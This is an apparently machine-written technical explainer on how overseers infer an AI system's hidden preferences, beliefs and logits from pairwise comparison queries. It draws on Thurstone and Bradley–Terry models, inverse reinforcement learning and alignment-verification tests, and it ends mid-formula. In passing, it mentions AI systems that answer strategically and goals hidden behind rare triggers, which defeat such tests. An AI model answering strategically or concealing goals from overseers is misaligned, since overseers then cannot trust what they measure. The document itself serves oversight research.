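# Inferring an AI system's hidden internal state from comparative queries

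## Comparison queries and the hidden states they are used to find

A comparison query is a question whose answer gives only the ranking of two or more options on some quantity. Opticians use such queries because a patient who could never state a prescription can still tell which of two lenses makes the letters sharper, and after enough pairs the optician has the prescription. Researchers put comparison queries to AI systems for much the same reason. An overseer, meaning anyone whose job is to check what a system is like, may want to know what the system prefers, how likely it thinks an event is, or how close it came to writing a different word. This information is called "hidden state" when it lies inside the system and the overseer cannot read it directly. The system replies "A" or "B" to each query, and the overseer infers the hidden state from many such replies.

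### What the overseer may be looking for

Much of the recent interest is in preferences and goals. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world and asked language models, pair by pair, which state they would prefer. In one description, the model receives a pet parrot; in another, AIs gain the legal right to own property. Researchers summarise such choices by giving each outcome a utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the system prefers. For an agent that acts over many steps, they more often use a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action, and model the agent as maximising the sum of those numbers over time.

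Inferring beliefs requires a different kind of question, such as whether a drought in Spain or a flood in Bangladesh is more likely next year. An agent's beliefs include its world model, which is its internal account of how its environment responds to its actions. An overseer could ask for probabilities directly, but the answers can be incoherent. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4's probabilities for logically related events systematically violated the rules of probability theory, in ways that resemble human errors. Comparisons don't eliminate incoherence, but ordering two events is easier than giving each a calibrated probability.

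One concrete hidden state is a language model's set of output scores. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), then converts these scores into probabilities and outputs one token. One comparison query is whether "blue" or "grey" has the higher logit after the words "The sky was". If the model always outputs its top-scoring token, each output shows that that token scored higher than the alternatives.

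A neural network represents things such as colours, places and numbers as patterns of activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. To study how a model represents colour, one can ask it whether orange is more like red or more like green. Psychologists have long collected similarity judgments from people and used them to draw maps in which similar items lie close together. Ku and colleagues report that the same procedure applied to language models recovers the colour wheel and, for musical pitch, a helix in which notes an octave apart lie near each other, although the models had learned mostly from text. Those experiments used similarity ratings, but odd-one-out questions serve the same purpose and are true comparisons.

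Logits and activations are numbers in a machine, so someone with access to the machine can check what the overseer has recovered. Preferences cannot be checked this way. People disagree about whether language models have preferences in any meaningful sense, and a utility function fitted to a system's choices only summarizes those choices until other evidence links it to something inside the system.

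### Why ask for comparisons

An overseer with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the weights (the network's learned connection strengths), the activations, or both. Ku and colleagues point out that companies keep the weights of many leading systems private, so outsiders can study only how those systems behave. White-box access helps a great deal. For instance, a researcher can replace the activations at one place in the network and see how the output changes. But what a network has learned is spread over billions of connections, and the ones that hold a goal or a belief are not labelled, so questions remain useful even to people with white-box access.

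The argument for asking those questions as comparisons is about a century old. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone set out to measure qualities that no instrument can, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens and children's drawings. His method required only that an observer could judge which of two specimens had more of the quality. He later described it in *The Measurement of Value* as "entirely independent of any physical measurement". Ralph Bradley, who published the other standard model of such judgments with Milton Terry in 1952, came to the problem through taste tests. His *Paired Comparisons* (1982) recommends comparing items in pairs in experiments where "no natural measuring scale is available". The same difficulty arises with AI systems. If one system rates an outcome 7 out of 10 and another rates it 5, they may differ in how much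 they favour it or only in how they use the numbers. Asking each system to choose between two outcomes requires no shared numerical scale.

Comparisons also force an answer. Thurstone's basic procedure did not allow his observers to call two specimens equal, and the prompt that Mazeika and colleagues used ends by telling the model to respond with only "A" or "B". A forced choice, which requires the system to name one of the options, can reveal associations that a direct question misses in systems trained to be cautious. When asked directly whether women are poor at management, GPT-4 advised against stereotyping. But when asked to pair words with either "Julia" or "Ben", in an experiment that Ku and colleagues describe, it often paired "home" and "wedding" with Julia and "office" and "salary" with Ben. An association between words is weaker than a belief about women, however, and does not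 by itself establish one.

A forced-choice query requires even a system with no preference to name an option, and the reply may then depend on the wording or on which option comes first. Researchers therefore treat the whole procedure, including the wording and the answer format, as the elicitation instrument, and any measured preference is relative to that procedure.

### A respondent without noise

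In the simplest model of a respondent, each option $x$ has a hidden score $u(x)$, and the system chooses A over B exactly when

$$u(A) > u(B).$$

Choices made this way are transitive, so a system that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Each answer shows which option has the higher score, but not by how much.

Suppose that an agent chooses between delivery plans, each with a rating for speed and a rating for safety, and that its score for a plan is a weighted sum of the two:

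$$u = w_1 \times \text{speed} + w_2 \times \text{safety}.$$

The overseer knows the ratings and wants to find the weights, which for simplicity are both positive. Plan A has speed 3 and safety 1, and plan B has speed 1 and safety 2. The agent chooses A if $3w_1 + w_2$ exceeds $w_1 + 2w_2$, that is, if $2w_1 > w_2$. The weights form an arrow from the origin of a graph with the speed weight on the horizontal axis and the safety weight on the vertical axis. The agent's answer shows which side of the line $w_2 = 2w_1$ the arrow is on.

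If the true weights are 1 for speed and 3 for safety, plan A scores 6 and plan B scores 7. The agent chooses B, so its arrow must be steeper than about 63 degrees. The overseer can then offer a more tempting alternative, plan C, with speed 5 and safety 1, against plan D, which has the same ratings as B. The dividing line is now $w_2 = 4w_1$. Plan C scores 8, so the agent chooses it, which means the arrow must lie below about 76 degrees. The two answers have narrowed the range of possible angles from 90 degrees to about 13. Choosing the second pair based on the first answer is an example of adaptive querying.

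More questions of this kind can't distinguish weights of 1 and 3 from weights of 2 and 6, because doubling both weights doesn't change any choice. The two pairs belong to the same equivalence class, the set of hidden states that would give the same answers to every allowed query. A feature of the hidden state is identifiable if unlimited answers would determine it. Here, the direction of the arrow formed by the two weights is identifiable, but not its length.

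With more than two features the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart, but the rule is the same. Write $\phi(A)$ for the list of A's ratings and $w$ for the list of weights. Choosing A over B then means that

$$w \cdot (\phi(A) - \phi(B)) > 0.$$

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) use this geometry in *Value Alignment Verification* to build a "driver's test" for robots. In one version, the tester knows which weights would be acceptable and can ask the robot only which of two courses of action it prefers. On a small simulated island, two questions were enough: whether the robot would rather reach its goal than keep walking, and whether it would rather walk on land than enter the water. The guarantee assumes that the robot's reward is a weighted sum of features that the tester shares, which Brown, Schneider and colleagues consider their biggest assumption. Unlike a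 delivery agent in a worked example, a language model doesn't come with such a list of features.

In most work that uses this mathematics, a human answers the queries. For *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), people compared pairs of simulated car trajectories, and an algorithm inferred how much weight they put on seven features, including speed and distance to other cars. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) notes that one passenger may want an aggressive car and another a defensive one, and comparisons can reveal which. A hand-written list of features may leave out something people care about, so in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), Katz, Maleki and colleagues had a neural network learn an additional feature from the same comparisons. Developers of language models also train on people's choices between pairs of responses.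 In the overseer's problem, the AI system does the choosing instead. The two cases are easy to confuse, and Mazeika and colleagues warn against mistaking a reward model trained on human feedback for the language model's own values.

### When the same question gets different answers

Thurstone started from the observation that a person who compares the same two items on different occasions will sometimes reverse their judgment. Language models do this too. They usually draw each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce "A" one time and "B" the next.

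Thurstone's explanation was that each specimen produces a fluctuating impression. The observer compares the two impressions of the moment, and the better one wins. In the form that Mazeika and colleagues apply to language models, option A has an average score $\mu_A$ and a spread (standard deviation) $\sigma_A$, the noise is normally distributed and independent between options, and

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

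where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability between 0 and 1. This is the Thurstonian model. Thurstone's full law also allowed the two impressions to rise and fall together, as when a judge in a generous mood marks both specimens up. He saw that if every pair had its own correlation, each new pair would bring a new unknown and the equations could never catch up, so some simplifying assumption is unavoidable. His simplest case gives all options the same spread.

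The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve in place of the normal one:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}.$$

When the scores differ by 1, the respondent picks the higher-scoring option about 73% of the time, since $1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to a 1928 paper by Ernst Zermelo on rating chess players. Bradley and Terry rediscovered the formula independently.

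| Score gap | No noise | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone, each spread 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | tie | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 73% | 76% |
| 2 | 100% | 88% | 92% |
| 3 | 100% | 95% | 98% |

Both are random utility models, in which independent noise is added to the hidden scores before they are compared. Normal noise gives Thurstone's formula, while noise from the Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random quantities, gives Bradley–Terry. Normal noise can be justified psychologically by treating an impression as the average of many small stimuli, and Gumbel noise by treating it as the strongest of them. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the fitted models are usually very similar, so the choice matters little.

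Unequal noise matters more. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, another of Thurstone's papers, describes a case where one score gap is two-thirds the size of another, but observers notice both 71% of the time because the options in the wider gap fluctuate more. A Bradley–Terry model would treat the two gaps as equal because it assumes the same noise level for every option.

Repeating a question reduces the effect of noise and helps estimate the size of the score gap. In the delivery example both score gaps were exactly 1, so under Bradley–Terry a single answer puts the arrow on the wrong side of the line 27% of the time, and the chance that both answers are right is only 53%. If the overseer asks one of the questions nine times and takes the majority, the chance of getting the right side of that line rises to about 93%, provided the errors are independent. The split between the answers also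 reveals the size of the gap, whereas a noise-free respondent would give the same answer every time whatever the size. Under Bradley–Terry, a choice share of $p$ implies a gap of $\ln(p/(1-p))$. This estimate is rough when there are few repeats. Seven As out of ten imply a gap of 0.85, and eight imply 1.39. Ten out of ten imply an infinite gap, and only comparisons with other options can then give a finite estimate.

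In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) gave GPT-5.1 all 10,296 pairs of 144 classroom scenarios ten times each, five times in each order, and used the share of times it chose a scenario as the probability that it preferred that scenario. Swapping the order keeps a position bias from looking like a preference, which repetition alone would not do. A model that always answers "A" would seem perfectly decisive if the order were fixed, but with the order balanced it chooses each scenario 50% of the time. Autenrieth interprets a 50% share as a weak preference, but it could equally come from a position bias strong enough to hide a real preference.

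Scores fitted to all the answers together also predict choices between pairs that nobody asked about. Bradley analyses a taste test with 372 comparisons among four versions of a product, in which no taster compared the third version with the fourth. Both were compared with the other two versions often enough to receive scores, and those scores imply that tasters would choose the third over the fourth about 62% of the time. Such predictions can be tested by setting some answers aside before fitting. Held-out accuracy is the share of those answers that the fitted model predicts correctly.

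## Deciding what to recover and what comparisons cannot tell apart

A fitted model can predict every held-out answer correctly and still describe the wrong hidden state, because different hidden states can produce the same answers. Whether this matters depends on how the overseer plans to use the result, so the first step is to decide what to recover and determine which hidden states the available queries cannot distinguish.

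Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a formal condition. Let $f(R)$ be the unlimited data that a hidden reward function $R$ would generate, and let $g(R)$ be whatever the overseer wants to calculate from it, such as the agent's best course of action. The data are sufficient if, for any two reward functions,

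$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

Members of an equivalence class may therefore differ only in ways that do not affect $g$. An overseer needs only a ranking to predict which of two outcomes a system would pick, but needs more to predict what risks it would take. The same reasoning applies to hidden states other than rewards. For example, swapping two units in a neural network, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the outputs.

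### Rankings, gambles and noise

Suppose a delivery agent prefers on-time delivery to late delivery, and late delivery to none. Many sets of utilities fit that ranking.

| Utility of lost, late, on time | Late for certain, or a coin flip between lost and on time? | How often it picks late over lost under Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 10 | coin flip (average 5.5 against 2) | 73% |
| 1, 9, 10 | late (9 against 5.5) | over 99.9% |
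| 2, 4, 20 | coin flip (11 against 4) | 88% |
| 6, 7, 15 | coin flip (10.5 against 7) | 73% |

If the agent chooses without noise and the overseer asks only about certain outcomes, all four sets give identical answers, as would any other three numbers in the same order. Such choices determine utility only up to an increasing transformation, which is any change to the numbers that preserves their order. The overseer in the earlier example recovered the weights on speed and safety up to a common factor, but only because the score was known to be a weighted sum of two known ratings.

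Gambles reveal more. An agent with utilities 1, 2 and 10 regards a late parcel as almost as bad as a lost one, so it would risk losing the parcel for an even chance of delivering it on time. With utilities 1, 9 and 10, it would accept the delay. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s how far such questions can go. They considered lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with stated probabilities. If an agent's choices between lotteries satisfy certain consistency conditions, the agent acts as if it were maximising the average of some utility function, and that function is unique up to a positive affine transformation:

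$$u'(x) = a\,u(x) + b, \qquad a > 0.$$

This leaves the overseer free to choose the zero point and the unit. Let a lost parcel have utility 0 and a punctual one utility 1. The overseer then looks for the probability of punctual delivery at which the agent is indifferent between the gamble and a parcel that is certain to be late. That probability is the utility of a late parcel on this scale, which is 1/9 for the agent with utilities 1, 2 and 10, and 8/9 for the agent with 1, 9 and 10. Each answer can halve the range in which the probability lies, so seven answers locate it to within 0.01. The sets 2, 4, 20 and 6, 7, 15 also give 1/9, and no gamble can distinguish them from 1, 2, 10. Because the unit is arbitrary, these utilities also can't show that one system cares more about late parcels than another.

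The method depends on the consistency conditions. One of them, independence, requires that mixing the same third outcome into both options, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them. People often violate it, so an overseer has reason to test it before treating an AI system's answers as utilities.

The last column of the table shows that noisy answers carry information about the size of utility differences even without gambles. Only adding the same amount to every utility leaves all the percentages unchanged. Skalse and colleagues point out that, oddly, noisy comparisons can therefore be more informative than perfect ones.

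But the overseer has to know the noise. If the parameter $\beta$ measures how consistent the agent is, the model becomes

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(u_A - u_B)}},$$

and the choices determine only the product $\beta(u_A - u_B)$. A gap of 2 with $\beta = 1$ and a gap of 1 with $\beta = 2$ both give 88%. If a language model's choices become more consistent after an update, its preferences may have grown stronger or its answers may simply have become less noisy. The shape of the noise matters too, mostly for lopsided choices. Under Bradley–Terry, a share of 99.9% implies a gap about seven times as large as a share of 73% does. Under Thurstone's model with equal spreads, it is only about five times as large.

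### Agents that act over time

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The standard setting has states, actions, probabilities for where each action leads, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks the value of a reward for each step of delay. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Write $R$ for the list of rewards, one per state, $P_\pi$ for the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows policy $\pi$, and $P_a$ for the table when it takes action $a$ instead. In the form that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use, the policy is optimal exactly when, for every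 action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ lists the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from each state onwards, so the inequality means that no action leads to a higher expected discounted reward than the policy's own action. Each inequality, like each answer in the delivery example, rules out part of the space of possible reward functions. The remaining region always contains the reward function that is zero everywhere, because it makes all actions equally good.

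Other members of the region can look much more plausible. In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described potential shaping, which changes a reward function without changing what the agent should do. Assign any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state, with 0 for states where the task ends, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose an agent can reach a goal through a hall or through a garden, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The hall route gives a reward of 0 for the first step and 10 for the second, which is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$ at the start. The garden route gives 4 and then 5, which is worth 8.5, so the agent takes the hall. Now let $\Phi$ be 10 for the hall and 0 everywhere else. The reward for entering the hall becomes 9, and the reward for going from the hall to the goal becomes 0. The two routes are still worth 9 and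 8.5, so the agent behaves the same way, but it appears to want to reach the goal under the original rewards and to be in the hall under the new ones.

This works for any potential because the added terms cancel along the route:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left(\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the task ends at step $T$, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and it is the same for every route from a given start. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the order of all policies therefore stays the same. Conversely, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a change to the rewards for individual moves preserves optimal behaviour in every environment only if it has this form, apart from a change of unit or zero point.

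Comparison queries can get around potential shaping if the overseer asks about parts of a route. An agent that compares whole routes from the start will give the same answers under both reward functions. If it compares only the last step from the hall with the last step from the garden, its answer depends on the reward function. It prefers the hall's last step if the hall's reward is 10 and the garden's is 5, and the garden's if the rewards are 0 and 5. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. With Bradley–Terry noise of known size, unlimited comparisons between fragments of behaviour determine the reward of every possible move exactly, while comparisons between complete trajectories leave potential shaping undetected. The proof allows very short fragments, even empty ones, and assumes that the agent counts only the reward inside each fragment. A language model might well break that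 assumption by considering how it reached the hall when asked about the last step from there.

A reward function that predicts behaviour in one environment may also fail in another. Suppose a move leads to a paved road or a muddy track with equal probability. Rewards of 10 for the road and 0 for the track have the same average as rewards of 5 and 5, so an agent choosing between actions behaves identically under either. In a new environment where the move leads to the road 90% of the time, the averages become 9 and 5. Skalse and colleagues show that when rewards can depend on where a move leads, enough such changes in probability leave the inferred reward practically unconstrained in the new environment. Their result applies to any data, including choices between actions, that depend on rewards only through these averages. Asking the agent to compare arriving at the road with arriving at the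 track would avoid the problem.

Differences between environments can also help the overseer. Amin and Singh describe an agent on a grid that always takes the shortest path to a square called x. Another square, y, may also be rewarding, but the agent's behaviour doesn't show this while x is close. The experimenter then moves the walls, and the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If the discount factor $\gamma$ were 0.8, this choice would mean that y's reward is more than $0.8^7$, or 21%, of x's.

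Amin and Singh call ambiguity of this kind experimental because further experiments can remove it. The rest, which they call representational, consists of the unit, the zero point, and the fact that zero reward everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. An experimenter who could build any environment would need very few experiments to remove the experimental part. In their procedure, the agent first chooses between pairs of states, many pairs at once, until the experimenter has identified the best and worst states. The experimenter then builds environments in which the agent can either stay in an intermediate state or gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds after each observation. This applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's method to every state in parallel. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 21 environments would be enough.

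Real experimenters have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also ran simulations in which they could only add or remove walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The best method that used a single maze misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. After 25 mazes, chosen using the results of earlier ones, the largest error averaged 0.27.

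These experiments succeed partly because Amin and Singh attach rewards to states, regardless of the move that led there. If rewards can depend on the move, as in the hall and the garden, changing the walls never removes the ambiguity from potential shaping. Another option is to vary how steeply the agent discounts the future. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that observing an agent under two discount factors can resolve the ambiguity, provided that its choices are random in a specific way called entropy regularisation.

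### Separating goals from errors

All of these results assume that the agent pursues its goals competently, or with random errors of a known kind. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes an agent as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is its reward function and $p$ is its planner, the process that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, $p(R)$, and many pairs produce the same policy.

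The delivery agent from earlier gave two plans scores of 6 and 7 and chose the second. Another agent might score them at −6 and −7 and always choose the lowest score. This agent minimises $-R$ where the first maximises $R$, so the two would give the same answer to every question. Noise in the answers doesn't help to distinguish them, because the formula with $\beta$ gives the same probabilities if both $\beta$ and the utilities change sign. Anyone who fits a Bradley–Terry model rules out the minimiser in advance by assuming that $\beta$ is positive. Other explanations are also possible, since the planner might ignore the reward, which makes any reward function compatible with any behaviour. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help.

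The difference matters even when the behaviour is the same. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI system that infers a person's goals to serve them, and a system that settled on $-R$ would work against that person. For an overseer studying an AI system, the difference matters most when the system is about to change. A more capable successor might have the same goals and make fewer errors. An overseer who had mistaken an error for a goal would then wrongly expect the successor to do more of what the error produced.

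Choosing the simplest explanation may not lead to a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program, so the minimiser of $-R$ is about as simple as the maximiser of $R$. Some absurd explanations may be even simpler. The agent might have no goals and a planner that lists what it does in each state, or it might be perfectly rational and receive a reward of 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else. Any explanation that fits must be able to generate the agent's behaviour, and these two need little more than a description of that behaviour. A sensible account of a person must also include details such as how much an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate, and why it changes what they will pay for wine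 by less.

The argument about minus signs is convincing because it needs only a programming language in which negation adds little to a program's length. The claim that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones is less certain. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture, and their evidence is about humans, who have many biases and disagree about what counts as a rational choice. The claim may be weaker for an artificial agent with a simple planner.

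Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour. The most common is that the agent is roughly rational and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This rules out an agent that is trying to minimise its reward, but it leads the observer to interpret a repeated mistake as something the agent wanted. Some researchers instead model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in starting from a roughly rational planner and letting it adapt to the agent's actual behaviour. They also observe that people constantly attribute goals to one another and often agree, which suggests that humans share some of these assumptions.

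Knowing how a system came about can also help. One could try to explain human biases as sensible adaptations to the conditions in which people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice, and it would work only if human goals were roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not. Developers know much more about the origins of an AI system. If programmers wrote a chess engine's search procedure and its scoring of positions as separate code, anyone with the code can tell the planner from the reward. Developers of a trained neural network know its training objective, so they have good reason to doubt that a network that scores well is trying to score badly. But training a network on an objective doesn't guarantee that the network has it as a goal, just as evolution did not give people the goal of spreading their genes. The overseer also has to allow for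 false beliefs, which can make a sensible agent look mistaken, and for systems that answer strategically.

### Asking for less

Sometimes the overseer already knows what the agent ought to value and only needs to check whether it does. Brown and colleagues call a robot exactly aligned with a human if every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward function is also optimal under the human's. The robot's reward values can differ from the human's, so the overseer only has to find out whether they lie in the range that meets this condition.

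Suppose the delivery agent will only ever choose between plans A, B and C, which have speed and safety ratings of (3, 1), (1, 2) and (5, 1), and its weights on both are positive. The human's weights are 1 for speed and 3 for safety, so the plans score 6, 7 and 8, and the human wants C. We already know the agent prefers C to A, because C is faster and equally safe. The only useful question is whether it prefers C to B, and every agent that says yes is acceptable. That takes one answer, whereas working out the direction of the agent's weights to within one degree could take seven.

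Brown and colleagues construct such tests for agents that act over time. For each state $s$, they take an action $a$ that is best by the human's standards and an action $b$ that is not. They then calculate the features, such as time spent in water, that would accumulate after each action if the agent went on to follow the human's best policy. If $\phi(s,a)$ and $\phi(s,b)$ are the two lists of totals, the robot's weights $w'$ should satisfy

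$$w' \cdot \left(\phi(s,a) - \phi(s,b)\right) > 0.$$

These inequalities define a flat-sided region that Brown and colleagues call the aligned reward polytope. The tester uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to remove the inequalities that follow from others, such as the one comparing C with A. The tester then chooses trajectory comparisons whose correct answers guarantee the remaining inequalities. This procedure produced the two questions for the small island described earlier.

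The inequalities are strict because an indifferent robot is not safe. A robot that assigns zero reward to everything may happen to act as the human would, but it has no reason to keep doing so. A forced choice can hide this indifference, since a robot that answers at random passes a two-question test one time in four. The tester can guard against this by repeating the questions.

Brown and colleagues also prove that a test of two queries can establish approximate alignment in an infinite family of environments, whereas Amin and Singh's method for learning the reward function needs a number of queries that grows with the logarithm of the number of states. Each query in the two-query test consists of building a special environment and observing everything the robot would do in it, which gives much more information than an answer of "A" or "B". The difference in the number of queries is therefore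 less dramatic than it sounds.

Human testers often can't write down their own values, so Brown and colleagues first collect a person's preferences between trajectories and then build the test from them. The test can be no better than those preferences. They tried this on simulated driving with a simulated human. The best tests classified every candidate reward function correctly, and one of them used only six of the 100 comparisons collected. A pilot study with real human preferences reached 72% accuracy.

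Even without a standard to check against, the overseer can avoid learning details that don't affect behaviour. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual way of choosing questions wastes many of them. That method picks the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about the reward function's parameters, and it treats every parameter as equally important. If a delivery agent will work only during the day, questions about how heavily its reward function penalises noise at night reduce uncertainty but have no practical use.

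In their method, the overseer first chooses a measure of how similar two reward functions are for the purpose at hand. The algorithm then looks for a question whose answer should leave the remaining candidates as similar as possible on that measure. Once all plausible candidates are equivalent in this sense, further questions would not help. Ellis and colleagues tested three such measures. One compares how well two reward functions predict each other's answers, and another compares how they rank trajectories. The third, EPIC distance, ignores differences due to potential shaping, so it would treat the two versions of the hall and garden as the same.

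In three experiments, the algorithm asked its questions in one domain and the learned reward function had to work in another. In the first, the algorithm learned where a robot arm should hold a spoon to feed a patient, using comparisons made with one model of arm, and was tested on a different model. In the second, it learned standards of writing quality from comments on a Reddit forum about veterinary questions and had to apply them to a philosophy forum. The third used artificial data with 15 features. In all three, the learned rewards carried over better than those from the standard method, by up to 85%. On the Reddit data, however, the version that aimed at predicting answers ranked trajectories better than the version designed for ranking.

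A program simulated all the answers in these experiments, and about 95% of them agreed with the true reward function. The measures that predict answers or compare rankings also need examples of the situations in which the agent will operate. That requirement is reasonable for a robot arm, but a general-purpose language model has no fixed list of situations. If its users use it for something new, the details that the overseer skipped may be the ones that matter.

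## How many comparisons are needed and which to ask next

The number of questions an overseer needs depends mainly on how many hidden states are possible. Suppose there are $N$ of them, and no two would give the same answers to every question. After $k$ questions with two possible replies each, there are at most $2^k$ different records of replies. If $2^k$ is smaller than $N$, at least two hidden states must share a record, and the overseer cannot tell them apart. A procedure that always finds the right one therefore needs, in the worst case, at least

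$$k \ge \log_2 N$$

answers. A logarithm to base 2 counts bits, so the bound means that a yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit. Adaptive querying doesn't get around it, because each question still has only two replies.

In the delivery example, two answers cut the range of angles from 90 degrees to about 13, a factor of seven rather than the four expected from two bits. The overseer was lucky to get an unlikely answer, which rules out more than a likely one. If every angle was equally likely at the start, the agent had only a 30% chance of choosing plan B over plan A. Averaged over both replies, that question gave 0.88 bits. A noise-free answer gives a full bit on average only when both replies are equally likely.

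### Ranking 500 outcomes

The 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues wrote form 124,750 pairs. They can be ranked in 500! ways, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 3,770, so no method can guarantee a full ranking with fewer answers. An overseer can get close to this minimum by placing each new outcome by bisecting the list so far. This never takes more than 3,989 answers, because the remaining comparisons follow from transitivity.

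Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, showed how to use far fewer comparisons when the overseer knows each outcome's position in a space of $d$ dimensions. They assume that the respondent has an ideal point in that space, which the overseer doesn't know, and prefers whichever outcome is closer to it.

Suppose the delivery agent has an ideal hour for a parcel to arrive, and ranks the options 9:00, 11:00 and 17:00 by how close they are to it. Three options normally allow six rankings, but the agent can't rank 11:00 last, because any ideal hour is closer to 11:00 than to at least one of the other two. That leaves four rankings. The boundaries between them are at 10:00, 13:00 and 14:00, the midpoints of the three pairs of options. If the agent prefers 9:00 to 17:00, its ideal hour is before 13:00.

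In two dimensions each boundary is a line, and in higher dimensions it is a hyperplane, the counterpart of a plane. Together the boundaries cut the space into cells, and all the ideal points in one cell produce the same ranking. The number of cells grows roughly as

$$\frac{n^{2d}}{2^d\, d!}$$

for $n$ outcomes, which is far slower than $n!$. Identifying a cell takes on the order of $2d \log_2 n$ bits. For 500 outcomes in ten dimensions that is about 180, and including the denominator brings it down to about 148.

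Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm takes the outcomes in random order and compares each new one with those it has already placed. It asks about a pair only if the boundary between the two outcomes passes through the region where the ideal point must lie. Otherwise the answer is already certain, and the algorithm fills it in. For example, an agent that prefers 11:00 to 9:00 and 9:00 to 17:00 has an ideal hour between 10:00 and 13:00. If the overseer adds delivery at 20:00, the boundaries between it and the other three times are at 14:30, 15:30 and 18:30. None of these falls between 10:00 and 13:00, so the algorithm ranks 20:00 last without asking anything.

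As the region shrinks, the algorithm can infer more of the answers without asking. Once it has placed $k$ outcomes, the chance that it must ask any particular question about the next one is at most a constant divided by $k^2$. There are $k$ such questions, so placing the next outcome takes, on average, at most that constant divided by $k$ questions. The total over all outcomes therefore grows only as $d \log n$. In simulations with 100 outcomes and up to 100 dimensions, Jamieson and Nowak found that the algorithm never needed more than twice the minimum number of questions.

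That guarantee holds on average, when every possible ranking is equally likely, but the worst case takes many more questions. Even in two dimensions, the outcomes can be arranged so that one cell has $n-1$ sides. To be sure the ideal point is in that cell, the overseer must check every side, because a point just across one of them would change only one answer. For 500 outcomes, that means 499 questions instead of a few dozen. A goal that appears only in response to a rare trigger is hard to find for the same reason.

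Choosing pairs at random is also inefficient. The probability that $m$ random pairs out of $N$ determine the whole ranking is at most about $(m/N)^d$. In ten dimensions, a 50% chance of determining it requires 93% of the pairs, or more than 116,000. But an overseer may not need an exact ranking, since the pairs that remain undecided longest are near-ties, and getting a few of those wrong may not matter. If the overseer correctly ranks a random sample of $k$ outcomes, any full ranking that fits the map and those answers gets a fraction of pairs wrong on the order of $d/k^2$.

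### Bisecting with unreliable answers

Finding the direction of the delivery agent's two weights is easier, because the overseer is looking for a single angle. The first question should have its dividing line at 45 degrees, for example by comparing a plan with speed 2 and safety 1 to one with speed 1 and safety 2. Each later question puts the line in the middle of the remaining range. After ten correct answers, the range is $90/2^{10}$, or about 0.09 degrees. Researchers use the same kind of bisection to recover a language model's logits.

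Now suppose that the agent gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, at random. If $p$ is the error rate, each answer gives at most $1 - H(p)$ bits, where

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

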